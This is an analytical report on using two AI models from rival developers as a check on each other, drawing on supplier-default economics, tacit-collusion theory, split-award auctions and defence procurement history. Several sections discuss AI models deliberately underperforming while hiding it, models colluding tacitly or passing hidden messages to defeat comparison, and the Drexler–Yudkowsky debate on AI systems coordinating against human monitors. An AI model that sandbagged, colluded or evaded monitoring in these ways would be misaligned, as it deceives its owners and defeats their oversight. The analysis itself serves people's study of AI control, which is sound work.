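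The table also assumes that one working model is enough, so the owner must be able to tell which model has done the work. That is easy if the others openly refuse, but if they hide their underperformance, the owner might instead trust whatever most of the models agree on, which is the arrangement Eckhardt and Lee studied. They show that adding versions then makes a wrong result more likely on any input that more than half of the population gets wrong. In the hard-request example, a single model withholds on 6 per cent of requests, but the majority withholds on about 6.5 per cent when there are three models and 6.8 per cent when there are five. With enough models the figure approaches 10 per cent, because those that withhold nearly always outvote the others on hard requests. Eckhardt and Lee thought such an extreme case was perhaps highly unlikely in software.

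Improving the models can also make them less diverse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions' remaining failures more alike. Suppose the developers in the common-cause example eliminate all withholding except what the common cause produces. Each model now withholds 2 per cent of the time instead of 10. But the second model used to withhold in about 27 per cent of the cases in which the first did, and now it withholds in all of them, so the owner is paying for a backup that no longer helps.

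An owner may not know that a common cause exists. *Endogenous Fragility in Opaque Supply Chains* (Titton, 2024) models firms that can't see where their suppliers get their inputs. If the risks further up the chain are highly correlated, adding a supplier reduces the danger very little, because the new supplier probably shares the risks of the existing ones. Firms respond by spreading their orders less than would be best for society. AI owners are often in a similar position, since two developers may buy training data from the same vendor without telling their customers.

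### Why a buyer might prefer correlated suppliers

A finding by Babich and colleagues seems to contradict all this. In their model, two suppliers set their prices and a retailer then decides how much to order from each. Either supplier may default before delivering. The retailer does best when the defaults are perfectly correlated, even though a second supplier is then useless as insurance.

Suppose, as before, that the work is worth 100 to the buyer, costs almost nothing to supply, and each supplier defaults 10 per cent of the time. The buyer may order the full amount from both to be safe. In equilibrium, each supplier can charge exactly the value it adds, which is 100 multiplied by the chance that it delivers and the other doesn't.

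| Correlation | Buyer gets the work | Each supplier's price | Buyer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 9 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| 1 | 90% | 0 | 90 |

When suppliers default independently, each insures the buyer against the other's default and charges the full value of that insurance. If their defaults are perfectly correlated, neither offers anything the other doesn't, so they compete the price down to cost. The buyer then gets the work less often than with independent suppliers, but saves more on price than it loses. Babich and colleagues prove this for a buyer that knows its demand. When demand is uncertain, they prove it only for the extremes of correlation and rely on numerical examples for the levels in between. Their main example sets the chance of default at one half, which they call extremely high from a practical perspective.

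The result depends on suppliers tailoring their prices to the buyer's need for insurance. If both suppliers instead charged a fixed 4.5, the buyer would keep 90 with independent suppliers and 85.5 at a correlation of 0.5. Babich and colleagues also say that a buyer facing fixed prices would prefer independent suppliers. Most AI owners are probably closer to the fixed-price case, because developers sell to many customers from a published price list. A large government agency that negotiates its own contract is closer to the original model.

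It also depends on there being only two suppliers. With three independent suppliers, each adds value only when both of the others default, so by the same logic each can charge only 0.9. The buyer pays 2.7 in total, gets the work 99.9 per cent of the time and keeps 97.2, more than the 90 it would keep with any number of perfectly correlated suppliers. *Competition and Diversification Effects in Supply Chains with Supplier Default Risk*, the version that Babich and colleagues published in 2007, likewise predicts that a retailer with more suppliers may get the benefits of both competition and diversification.

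Finally, the price stays low only if the suppliers keep competing. Horn and Wolinsky argue that suppliers of close substitutes gain most from joining forces. Perfectly correlated suppliers are close substitutes, and together they could take the whole 90.

The suppliers' preferences affect how much variety the buyer can find. In Babich and colleagues' model, suppliers earn more when their defaults are less correlated, so they have a reason to use different technologies, materials and locations. *A Responsive-Pricing Retailer Sourcing from Competing Suppliers Facing Disruptions* finds an exception when the retailer can adjust its prices. A supplier with lower costs than its rival may then gain from higher correlation, and might buy from the same source as the rival to increase it. Market incentives therefore won't always give an AI owner a choice of dissimilar models.

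### How correlation defeats the yardstick

The retailer in Babich and colleagues' paper can at least tell when both suppliers have failed, because bankruptcy is easy to notice. When AI models hide their underperformance, their owner has to infer it by comparing their work. Correlation also makes this comparison less useful, because models that underperform together show less of a difference.

Suppose each model scores 12 points below its ability whenever it withholds. A gap between their scores appears only when one withholds and the other doesn't. At a correlation of 0.5, the second model also withholds in 55 per cent of the cases where the first does, so the comparison misses 55 per cent of the first model's withholding. In those cases the owner gets no warning and couldn't have used the second model as a backup either.

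The owner may also draw the wrong conclusion from the models' failures. Littlewood and colleagues describe the natural inference when a program fails on an unknown input: "it is probably a difficult demand". If a second program fails too, the inference seems stronger. For an AI owner, whether the inference is correct depends on the correlation between the two models.

Suppose 20 per cent of an owner's tasks are beyond both models, and each model withholds on a tenth of the rest. If they withhold independently, both do so on 0.8 per cent of all tasks. When both results are poor, there is then only about a 4 per cent chance that the models could have done better, so the owner is nearly always right to blame the task. That chance rises to 18 per cent if the correlation between the models' withholding is 0.5, and to 29 per cent if the correlation is 1. An owner who assumed independence would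 still put the chance at 4 per cent and would have no reason to investigate.

If both models always underperform by the same amount, the owner mistakes their scores for the limit of the technology and plans around them, perhaps by hiring more staff or dropping a project that either model could have completed. A third model would expose the shortfall only if it didn't underperform by the same amount.

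Knight and Leveson could count the failures their programs shared because they checked every answer against a reference program they presumed correct. An owner comparing two models has no such reference, except on tasks where it already knows what a good answer looks like.

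## Arguments over whether rival AI systems would withhold together

The models in these examples withhold on the same requests because they have something in common, and neither responds to the other. Suppliers may also withhold together because each expects the other to do so and gains by joining in. An owner would still face that risk after removing every common cause.

### With and without an agreement

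In an explicit agreement, the suppliers communicate and settle what each will do. Two developers might agree to raise their prices, or two AI agents that can send each other messages might agree to do poor work on a project.

Firms can collude tacitly, without communicating. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) explain in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, that firms competing repeatedly can keep prices high because each expects the others to retaliate if it undercuts them. Klemperer (2002) describes a German auction of radio spectrum in which the telephone companies Mannesmann and T-Mobil divided the blocks through their bids alone, each taking half at the same low price.

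Suppliers can even match their choices without any contact or shared history. They might both pick a focal point, an option that stands out to everyone, as two people who have to meet in a strange city might both go to the main railway station. They might also match because they reason alike. If two copies of a program face the same decision, each can count on the other to make the same choice. Some AI researchers think this also applies to different systems that reason in similar ways.

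Under competition law, whether collusion is illegal depends mostly on whether the firms talked, but talk matters much less in economic theory, as Fonseca and Normann (2012) point out in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*. No court will enforce an illegal agreement, so firms have the same incentives to keep to it whether or not they discussed it. Talking mainly helps them settle on one arrangement out of many. An owner that stops two models from exchanging messages therefore prevents an explicit agreement, but not tacit collusion or matching choices.

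### When tacit collusion can last

Suppose n developers offer equally good models that cost almost nothing to run, and the work is worth 100 a month to the owner. If the developers compete, the price falls to cost and they earn nothing. If they all charge 100 and share the work equally, each earns 100/n a month. A developer that charges slightly less than the others gets all the work for one month and earns nearly 100, but then a price war leaves all the developers with nothing.

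The choice depends on the discount factor, written δ (delta), which is what a developer would accept today in place of 1 next month. Sticking to the high price is worth (100/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …), which adds up to (100/n)/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 100. Collusion can therefore last if:

(100/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 100, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Collusion can last only if the discount factor is at least 0.5 with two suppliers, 0.67 with three and 0.8 with five. It is harder to sustain in larger groups because each member gets a smaller share of the profit from the high price, while the reward for undercutting stays the same.

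Most firms are patient enough to meet this condition easily. A developer that sets prices monthly and discounts the future at 1 per cent a month has a discount factor of about 0.99, which is high enough for collusion among 101 suppliers. But meeting the condition only shows that collusion could last once it started. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that whether the firms in a given industry will start colluding can't be predicted from theory.

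In experiments, participants acting as firms collude tacitly much more easily in small groups. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier studies with two experiments of their own on 368 participants. Tacit collusion fell from two firms to three and again from three to four. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, had found some collusion with two firms and none with four or five. A later study, *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, concludes that the number of firms affects collusion only by changing their incentives or making a joint outcome stand out.

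Fonseca and Normann tested how communication affects collusion. They had 168 students play firms in markets of two, four, six or eight, where the firm with the lowest price sold to every customer. In some rounds the students could chat for a minute before setting prices. Chat raised profits in markets of every size, but most in the medium-sized ones, perhaps because pairs often collude without it. When the experimenters switched the chat off, the firms went on colluding. An owner who cuts off communication between two AI systems may therefore fail to stop them from withholding together if they have already had time to coordinate.

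### What a buyer can do about it

Ivaldi and colleagues also work out how market conditions change the threshold, and a buyer can influence several of them:

| Condition | Discount factor two suppliers need | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| A newcomer undercuts both in any later month with probability μ | 1/(2 − μ) | 0.67 if μ = 0.5 |
| The suppliers compete only every T months | (1/2)^(1/T) | 0.94 if T = 12 |
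| Neither sees the other's price, and demand vanishes by chance with probability μ | 1/(2(1 − μ)) | 0.63 if μ = 0.2 |
| One supplier gets only a share s of the work | 1 − s | 0.9 if s = 0.1 |

The United States government has bought vaccines in bulk because, as in the third row, a large, infrequent order gives each bidder more to gain by undercutting and delays any retaliation. In the fourth row, a supplier that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival cheated or demand failed. To deter cheating, the suppliers have to start a price war in either case, so they lose some of the profit from colluding. If demand fails more than half the time, they can't collude at all.

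The last row applies directly to dual sourcing. A backup that receives 10 per cent of the work has much to gain by taking the other 90 and little to lose in a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from market shares, since unequal shares usually result from differences in cost or quality. An owner that divides the work itself, though, can choose unequal shares to give the backup a reason to undercut, provided it would really move the rest of the work to a backup that offered a lower price.

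A developer with a discount factor of 0.99 would still pass every test in the table. Innovation makes the tests harder to pass, because a firm that may soon overtake its rivals has less to gain from future collusion and less to fear from retaliation. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each month that a new model makes the existing arrangement worthless. That lowers the developer's effective discount factor to about 0.89, which is too low for collusion under yearly contracts or with a backup that gets a tenth of the work. Growth in demand makes the tests easier to pass, at least if it doesn't attract new competitors, because it makes future profits larger than present ones.

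### Why the theory fits developers better than models

All this describes companies that want revenue. Several of the assumptions fail when the suppliers are the AI systems themselves.

A model receives no share of the price, so it may gain nothing by undercutting a rival. A model with no memory of earlier requests can't respond to what a rival did last month, and a model whose goals don't extend beyond the present request has a discount factor of 0. Tacit collusion fails among such models, however few there are. An agent that keeps notes over a long project, or whose goals include some lasting result in the world, is closer to the firms in the theory.

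Colluding firms also have to notice cheating and punish it. A model doesn't normally see a rival's answers unless the owner shows them to it. It would presumably punish a rival for cheating by starting to do the work properly, which is what the owner wants and may not harm the rival.

But one failed assumption makes joint withholding easier. Firms need the threat of retaliation to collude because each is tempted to undercut the others. Suppose two models both want a project to fail. Neither gains by doing the work while the other withholds, so the 100 on the right of the inequality becomes 0. The condition then holds for any number of such models, even if none of them cares about the future. Each needs only to expect that the others will withhold too. Whether models withhold together therefore probably depends more on shared aims than on patience.

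### How splitting an order can weaken competition

An owner that commits to keeping two developers can encourage them to collude. In a split-award auction, each supplier names one price for the whole order and another for half of it. The buyer chooses the cheapest combination, which may be everything from one supplier or half from each. Anton and Yao (1992) showed in *Coordination in Split Award Auctions* that suppliers implicitly coordinate their bids even though they submit them separately.

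Suppose each of two suppliers would spend 100 to do the whole order but only 40 to do half, because the full order strains its capacity. Each knows the other's costs. If the buyer had to give the whole order to one supplier, competition would bring the price down to 100. In a split-award auction, each can ask 60 for half the order and 120 for all of it. The buyer takes half from each and pays 120 in total for work that costs the suppliers 80.

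Each supplier makes a profit of 20. Either could win the whole order by asking slightly less than 120, but it would then spend 100 and make slightly less than 20, so neither has a reason to undercut. The buyer pays the sum of the two half-prices, so either supplier can also block the split by asking a very high price for half. They therefore need half-prices that suit them both. In Anton and Yao's model, the suppliers don't know each other's costs, and the half-price doesn't depend on those costs, so a supplier with lower costs bids no lower.

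*Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies* (Anton, Brusco and Lopomo, 2009) extends the model to cases in which one supplier can sometimes fill the whole order more cheaply than two. Suppliers that want half the order ask a high price for the whole, a tactic that procurement specialists call "bid to lose". The buyer may still gain if splitting the order saves enough on production. In one example, the buyer pays 1.58 on average under the best split arrangement and 1.67 when a single winner takes everything. But the suppliers could settle on other arrangements, many of which cost the buyer more than 1.67. A cap on the price for half the order rules out the more expensive ones.

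They also obtained three years of bids by two contractors for an American missile. The contractors had to quote a price for each of several ways of dividing the order. Every year the buyer divided it, although one contractor had offered to supply everything for less:

| Year | Lowest bid for the whole order ($ million) | Price paid for the split ($ million) | Extra cost ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
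| 1 | 403.92 | 500.04 | 96.12 |
| 2 | 480.33 | 547.56 | 67.23 |
| 3 | 381.51 | 427.95 | 46.44 |

After the first year, both contractors could see that the buyer would pay a premium to keep two suppliers. In the first year, the possible splits of the order ranged in cost from $500 million to $556 million. By the third year they all cost between $428 million and $430 million, and the contractor that started with 86 per cent of the order had 43 per cent. Anton and colleagues think the contractors had probably raised their prices to capture what the split was worth to the buyer. They caution that this was a single project and that both contractors' costs were probably changing as they gained experience.

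An AI owner that promises to divide its work between two developers, whatever they charge, invites the same behaviour. It does better to keep the option of giving all the work to one of them. It might still have good reasons to split the work. *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (Anton and Yao, 1989) finds that a buyer may prefer split awards, despite their collusive features, because of how they affect suppliers' earlier investment. A third developer might weaken the collusive effect. *Combinatorial First-Price Auctions* notes that Anton and Yao's result may not hold with more than two bidders, because it relies on either of two bidders being able to veto the split alone.

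These results are about the prices firms bid for ordinary work. AI researchers debate whether the AI systems themselves would withhold together, mostly in cases where much more is at stake.

### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

Many people who worry about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human, have assumed that several such systems would collude. If they did, using one to check another would be pointless. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues that this assumption is wrong. He points out, as the AI researcher Paul Christiano did in 2015, that nobody has set out the premises that would make collusion inevitable.

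Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier, each with an opposite that makes it harder. Dual sourcing does well on some of them and badly on others:

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Two models from rival developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors have to take part | Many have to take part | Two is the smallest possible number |
| It works even if some defect | One defector ruins it | One model that does the work is enough, if the owner can recognise good work |
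| The actors are similar, with shared histories and aims | They differ in history and have opposed aims | They have different developers, but perhaps much the same training data |
| Any of them can communicate freely | Information passes only through a few controlled channels | The owner can keep them apart, unless they share files or a workspace |
| They act repeatedly and see what the others do | Each acts once and sees little | Separate requests without memory help the owner, and long projects don't |
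| All of them know these circumstances | They lack this shared knowledge | The owner needn't tell either model about the other, though each may guess |

Dual sourcing therefore fails outright only on numbers. It does best on the effect of a defector, although hidden underperformance largely removes that advantage.

Whether adding actors makes collusion harder also depends on whether a single defector can defeat it. One objection to Drexler is that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a plotter in a large circle can more easily gather enough allies for a coup. But a coup can succeed without everyone's support, whereas withholding by an owner's models fails if even one model does the work and the owner can tell. Each additional model is then another possible defector, and it doesn't help the plotters unless every other model joins too.

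Drexler also thinks that a sensible designer would want the helpful conditions anyway. A designer who wants good answers has reason to have several different systems propose solutions and others criticise them, and any one critic might expose a deception. Running a fixed model on a series of separate problems makes each decision close to a one-off. The designer can give each system only the information its task requires. Drexler treats copies of one model as a single source for many purposes, since they will give the same misleading answer to the same question.

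He argues only that some arrangements of AI systems would resist collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. Critics reply that this isn't much help in choosing a design now. If collusion is likely in most practical arrangements, knowing that a better one exists doesn't tell an owner whether its own is safe. They also note that large language models learn from much the same text, and that many models work over the internet, where communication is hard to control.

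Drexler's argument comes closer than the others in this debate to covering ordinary work. It concerns systems that answer questions, and he wants to prevent them from coordinating deceptive answers. He has in mind systems that deceive in pursuit of dangerous goals, but his six conditions apply just as well to two models that do poor work on an insurer's claims.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, replied to Drexler with the example of 20 systems that are much smarter than the people in charge of them and would all do better by cooperating with one another than by all defecting. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect that people could make them defect. He expects the systems would look for a way to get the better outcome, possibly one that people had not foreseen. They might not even have to communicate, because each could simulate a range of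 systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

He doesn't claim this is a proof, and he accepts that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include a defector. He also finds it plausible that fairly weak systems would fail to cooperate. But he asks what anyone could do with those weak systems to stop stronger ones from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler answers that systems with narrow abilities can still be excellent at engineering design, planning and testing defences, which would let people prepare before the stronger systems arrive.

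Yudkowsky's concession is some comfort to an AI owner who doesn't need its models to save the world. If present systems are too weak to cooperate reliably, a second one may be a useful check on ordinary work for now. His main argument also assumes that every system gains from cooperation. That is easy to imagine when they could gain control of the world's resources, but it is much harder to say what two models would gain by both mishandling a batch of claims, unless the poor work served some aim of theirs.

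Yudkowsky also objects to systems whose job is to detect one another's deceptions, because they have to think about other minds and how to deceive them. He would rather build a system that thinks only about a narrow technical problem. Dual sourcing mostly avoids this objection, because the owner can compare the two models' results itself and neither model has to think about the other.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare people who play AI systems off against each other to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can seize the treasure that pays for the rewards.

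The comparison is about a bid for power, but the page also rejects a proposal to catch hidden withholding of work by having an AI report any other that isn't trying its hardest at alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the monitor would be both clever enough to see through every trick and too simple to betray its owners. They also think this research gives misaligned systems an unusually strong motive to collude, because its success would end their chance of ever taking control. Few ordinary tasks would give a model such a motive.

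They also claim, more generally, that people who can't get good work out of one AI are unlikely to get it by adding more. This is too pessimistic for ordinary work, unless a common cause makes every model withhold. In the earlier example of hard requests, a second model still did 40 per cent of what the first withheld.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, describes how AI systems might come to trust each other. They might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy, or jointly build a third system to represent them all. People couldn't take part, because they couldn't tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. These mechanisms would make an explicit agreement much easier to keep, but they require abilities and access that an owner wouldn't give two models used for routine work. Yudkowsky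 and Soares are also discussing whether AI systems would respect human property, not whether they would withhold work together.

### Alliances between systems that distrust each other

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, thinks two misaligned systems would ally even though their aims probably differ from each other's as well as from ours. He finds two common arguments for this plausible, though he doesn't think either is needed. The first is that all very capable reasoners converge on similar methods, so each can predict the others and in effect choose for all of them. The second is that the systems would verify each other's code and build a joint successor.

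Ruthenis's own argument relies on how quickly the parties can negotiate. Rival oligarchs who hate each other still manage to exploit a population together. He imagines two colonial powers that are old enemies and a local tribe trying to play them off against each other. The tribe makes one of them a good offer. But the two powers meet far more often, understand each other much better, and have many other things to trade. By the time the tribe returns, the other power has heard about the offer and made a better one. Although the powers feel no loyalty to each other, the tribe loses because it is absent from most of the bargaining.

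This claim concerns a struggle for resources between superintelligences and people. It might extend to ordinary work if AI agents from different developers spent all day in the same workspace while their owner checked on them once a week. In the simplest form of dual sourcing, however, the owner has the advantage because it communicates with both models and they don't communicate with each other. They might still pass hidden messages in their work, as Ruthenis warns, but only if one model receives the other's output.

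Others agree that AI systems will eventually coordinate better than people do, but expect this ability to improve gradually and to vary between systems. They doubt that it comes automatically with intelligence. On this view, people may have to deal with systems that coordinate only modestly better than they do, and such systems might often do better by trading with people and working within the law than by fighting them. This argument is also about power, but gradual improvement would give owners some chance to notice ordinary joint withholding before it became reliable.

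### Whether two is too few

A view between Drexler's and Yudkowsky's is that the likelihood of collusion depends on the size and design of the arrangement. On this view, a large, carefully designed group of systems could make collusion very unlikely, but in a two-player game without constraints, collusion becomes almost certain as the systems approach superintelligence. The example given of a two-player game is AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.

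Dual sourcing and debate both use two models, but dual sourcing can place many more constraints on them. Debaters know they are in a debate, see each other's arguments and respond over several rounds. In dual sourcing, the owner can give each model the same task separately, with no memory of earlier tasks and without telling it that the other exists. As models become more capable, though, each may infer that the owner is probably running a rival, and an owner with only two models has no third result to compare with theirs.

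The same position also favours methods in which AI affects how fast a computation runs but not whether its result is correct. Some search programs, for example, use guesses to choose where to look first but check every solution by fixed rules, so a bad guess from an AI system can't make them accept a wrong answer. This protects strongly against deception but only weakly against withholding, because a system could slow the search by deliberately guessing badly, and its owner might conclude that the problem was just slow to solve.

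## The record of second sourcing in chips, weapons and car parts

Buyers of computer chips, fighter engines, missiles and car parts have all used second suppliers to protect themselves. When a buyer went without, the cause was a company holding something back or an accident stopping a factory, not the product itself. The record is therefore better evidence about developers that restrict or withdraw a model than about a model that withholds its work.

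### Intel's 386 and the second source that never came

Around 1980 Intel wanted the design of its 8086 processor to become the market standard. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that computer makers, notably IBM, wanted to be able to buy the chip from more than one company. Werdegar (1994) describes what happened next in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp*, an opinion for the Supreme Court of California.

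When Intel approached AMD, a rival chip maker, AMD wanted a lasting arrangement because it would have to abandon a partnership with Zilog. In February 1982 they signed a ten-year contract under which each could become a second source for the other's chips, in exchange partly for its own designs. AMD paid cash for the right to make the 8086 and, after an amendment in 1984, royalties for the next two generations.

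In mid-1984 Intel decided to be the only maker of its next chip, the 386. AMD could earn the right to make it only if Intel accepted enough of AMD's designs in exchange, so Intel decided to accept no more of them, without telling AMD or the public. An Intel manager wrote in 1985 that the company didn't need a second source for the 386, "especially since everyone assumes AMD will be one". Slater (1992), in *AMD Awarded 386 Rights, $15 Million Damages*, quotes a warning from another internal memo that an open sole-source policy would limit the market for the 386. Farrell and Gallini argue that the prospect of a second supplier attracts customers. Intel's managers evidently agreed, and saw that customers only had to believe a second supplier was coming.

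AMD went on believing for about two years that Intel would share the 386. The chip became available in July 1986, and AMD reverse-engineered it to produce its own version in March 1991. An arbitrator ruled that Intel had acted in bad faith, but also that Intel had never been obliged to accept AMD's designs and that AMD had wasted time it could have spent on its own chip. AMD had asked for $2.2 billion. It received $15 million, all for other breaches, and the right to use any Intel technology in its 386. An appeal court took that right away in 1993, and the state's supreme court restored it in December 1994, more than eight years after the 386 came out. The computer makers who had wanted a second source had no part in the dispute.

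An owner runs a similar risk if its second source is a cloud company that hosts the first developer's model under licence. The developer can license this year's model and keep next year's to itself, and the owner may not find out until it has built its procedures around the new model. Published weights are safer because the developer can't recall the copies, but it can still decline to publish the next version. A competitor that trains its own model doesn't need the first developer's permission. AMD ended up in roughly that position with its own 386, which Slater judged as good as Intel's and in some respects better.

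AMD's chip also ran software written for Intel's, so a computer maker could substitute one for the other. Even then, the two companies were in court over whether AMD could sell chips containing Intel's microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. AI models from different developers can't be swapped in this way, because they answer the same request differently and the owner has to test its procedures again with the second model.

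### How a rival engine changed Pratt & Whitney's terms

The US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters originally used the same engine, the F100, made by Pratt & Whitney. It was very powerful for its weight, but after it entered service in 1974 it wore out quickly. It could also stall in a way that forced the pilot to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engine F-16. Camm's study for the research organisation RAND, *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines*, reports that the Air Force and Pratt couldn't agree on who should pay to fix these problems. By then the Air Force was flying the aircraft and had no other engine to put in them.

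General Electric (GE) had lost the competitions to supply both fighters. In 1975 it built a demonstration engine with its own money, and in 1979 the Air Force began funding the work, partly as a threat to Pratt. The threat worked before the Air Force had ordered any of GE's new engines. *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* recounts that in December 1982 Pratt made an unsolicited offer to supply almost 2,300 engines at a fixed price, with warranties it had refused to give in 1977 and 1978. The Air Force turned the offer down because it expected a full competition to bring a better one.

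It then asked both companies for prices on the whole order and on shares of 25, 50 and 75 per cent. It also demanded an unusually strict warranty:

- The contractor had to repair any defect in materials or workmanship for three years or 1,000 flight hours.
- It had to cover the hottest parts of the engine for eight years or 3,000 cycles of use, and to repair or replace an engine that lost more than 2 per cent of its thrust or burned over 5 per cent more fuel than specified.
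- It had to guarantee a limit on how often mechanics would need to remove engines from aircraft between 1989 and 1995.

Bolkcom (2006), in *Proposed Termination of Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) F136 Alternate Engine*, a report for the US Congress, adds that both companies had to commit to six years of prices for both engines and support, which no contractor had agreed to before. The Air Force also wanted the engineering data it would need to buy spare parts elsewhere. A draft audit had just shown that the Air Force was paying Pratt $639 for a tube with an estimated cost of $12.

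In February 1984 the Air Force ordered 120 engines from GE and 40 from Pratt. Pratt had tried to prevent a split. It made an excellent offer for the whole order, but for anything less it priced its warranty at about three times what the Air Force thought it should cost. In Anton and Yao's model, a supplier can block a split this way, by asking a very high price for its part. The tactic failed here because the Air Force was willing to pay extra to have two suppliers. *Review of the Alternate Fighter Engine Competition*, by Congress's audit office (GAO), found that the split cost more than giving the whole order to either company. The Air Force justified the extra cost by the savings it expected from later competitions and by the contractors' greater responsiveness.

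Estimates of what the Air Force saved vary. Sullivan (2007), in the GAO testimony *Defense Acquisitions*, compares costs in the first four years with the programme's baseline estimate and finds savings of nearly 30 per cent on buying engines, about 16 per cent on running them, and about 21 per cent overall. Bolkcom traces a matching figure of 21 per cent, or $4 billion over 20 years, to Air Force statements from 1984 and 1987, so it must have been largely a forecast. That figure is also based on a comparison with the old F100, so some of the saving came from a more durable engine, which Pratt might have built without a competitor if someone had paid for it. Woolsey (2007), in *Institute for Defense Analyses Cost Estimate for the Joint Strike Fighter Engine*, puts the saving on engine purchases at 11 to 18 per cent, based on this competition and a smaller one run by the Navy.

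The improvement in the engines is less disputed. Both companies warranted their new models to last twice as long as the existing F100, and a chart in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Competition Saves Money and Increases Capability* rates their reliability and ease of maintenance at twice the earlier level. But the government had spent over $376 million developing GE's engine and another $600 million improving Pratt's. The total would have been higher if GE had not adapted an engine it had already designed for the B-1 bomber.

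An AI owner can copy much of this. It can ask two developers for prices on different shares of its work, hold them to those prices for several years, and keep its own instructions and test results in a form it could take to another developer. Camm also points out that a sole contractor can use any surprise as an excuse to reopen the agreement on terms better for itself, whereas the Air Force, with two contractors, could respond by moving future orders to the other. A developer that knows its customer can move work has the same reason for restraint.

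The warranty is harder to copy. Participants told Camm that they would have designed the same engines without it, and that it helped mainly by making each company reveal how well it expected its engine to perform. A developer could likewise guarantee that its model will complete a certain share of tasks. But it would base the guarantee on its own tests. If the model underperformed in those too, the developer would unknowingly promise less than the model could do. An engine does not withhold thrust on a test stand, so anyone with the right instruments can measure how much it can produce.

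In the smaller Navy competition, from 1986 to 1989, Pratt competed with GE to build GE's F404 engine from GE's drawings, so both companies were making the same design. Officials told Sullivan's team that the contractors became somewhat more responsive, but that neither had a reason to offer a better design. Similarly, an owner that buys one model through two competing cloud companies might get better service, but it would still get the same model.

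### The second engine for the F-35

The Pentagon later had the same argument over the F-35, a fighter meant for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Pratt made the main engine. Congress insisted on a second, which GE developed with Rolls-Royce, and either engine was meant to fit any F-35. From 2006 the Pentagon repeatedly tried to cancel the second engine, arguing that it would save no money and that relying on one supplier carried little risk.

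On the same day in March 2007, Sullivan and Woolsey gave Congress very different estimates:

| | Sullivan | Woolsey |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of a second engine | $3.6–4.5 billion (2002 dollars) | $8.8 billion (2006 dollars) |
| Saving needed to break even, production and support | 10.3–12.3% | 18% |
| Saving needed if only production is competitive | – | 40% |
| Savings in earlier engine competitions | About 21% over the engine's life | 11–18% of purchase costs |

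Much of the gap comes from support costs. Sullivan assumed that maintaining two kinds of engine would cost no more than maintaining one. Woolsey added the cost of repairing each engine, updating its software and improving its components separately, which seems more realistic. He also found no past competition that combined purchase and support, so he had no evidence on whether 18 per cent was achievable. On Woolsey's figures, buying a second engine only to save money was risky.

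Supporters of a second F-35 engine wanted it mostly for reasons other than saving money. Pentagon advisory groups expected only marginal savings but recommended it in 1998 and 2002 because it would keep more aircraft ready to fly, make the contractors more responsive and preserve a second company able to build such engines. Bolkcom observes that the American services had about 11 models of combat aircraft in 1984, so if a fault grounded one, another might do its job. The F-35 was going to end most of that variety. Those who wanted to cancel the second engine replied that engine faults had never grounded a whole fighter fleet, though Bolkcom notes that the Marine Corps grounded 106 Harrier jets in 2000 after a faulty engine bearing caused a crash.

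Congress had provided about $2.5 billion for the engine by 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*, and finishing its development would have cost another $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. The Pentagon ended the programme in 2011. Bolkcom had warned that the second engine would be at a disadvantage in any budget discussion because its costs were immediate and its benefits were at least a decade away.

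An owner could easily decide on the same grounds that a backup AI model isn't worth the money in a year when the first model works well. A backup model does cost much less than a second engine, because the rival developer has already paid for training, and splitting work between two models doesn't slow production the way splitting an engine order does. But the owner still has support costs like those Woolsey described, because it has to retest each model whenever the developer updates it and keep staff who know how to use both.

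The F-35 engines resemble a pair of AI models more than AMD's licensed chips do, because they had different designs but were meant to do the same job. But the Pentagon had specified exactly what each engine had to deliver to the aircraft. An owner that asks two models to assess an insurance claim or write a program seldom has such a complete specification, so when the answers differ, the owner may have to judge which is better.

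### Did a second missile maker lower costs?

The engine competitions are only a few cases, and nobody can observe what the government would have paid without them. Missiles allow a statistical comparison because the Pentagon bought some from one company and others from two. *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (Lyon, 2006) uses panel data, meaning repeated observations of the same tactical missiles over time.

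A simple comparison of costs could mislead because the government didn't choose at random where to add a supplier. Lyon found that it added one more often when the first supplier had had quality control problems, and where tacit collusion was likely to be difficult. The first pattern would make dual sourcing look worse than it was if troubled missiles cost more anyway, while the second would make it look better. After correcting for this selection, Lyon concluded that dual sourcing significantly reduced the government's costs. That is some evidence, at least for missiles, against Riordan and Sappington's theoretical argument that a second source usually isn't worth having.

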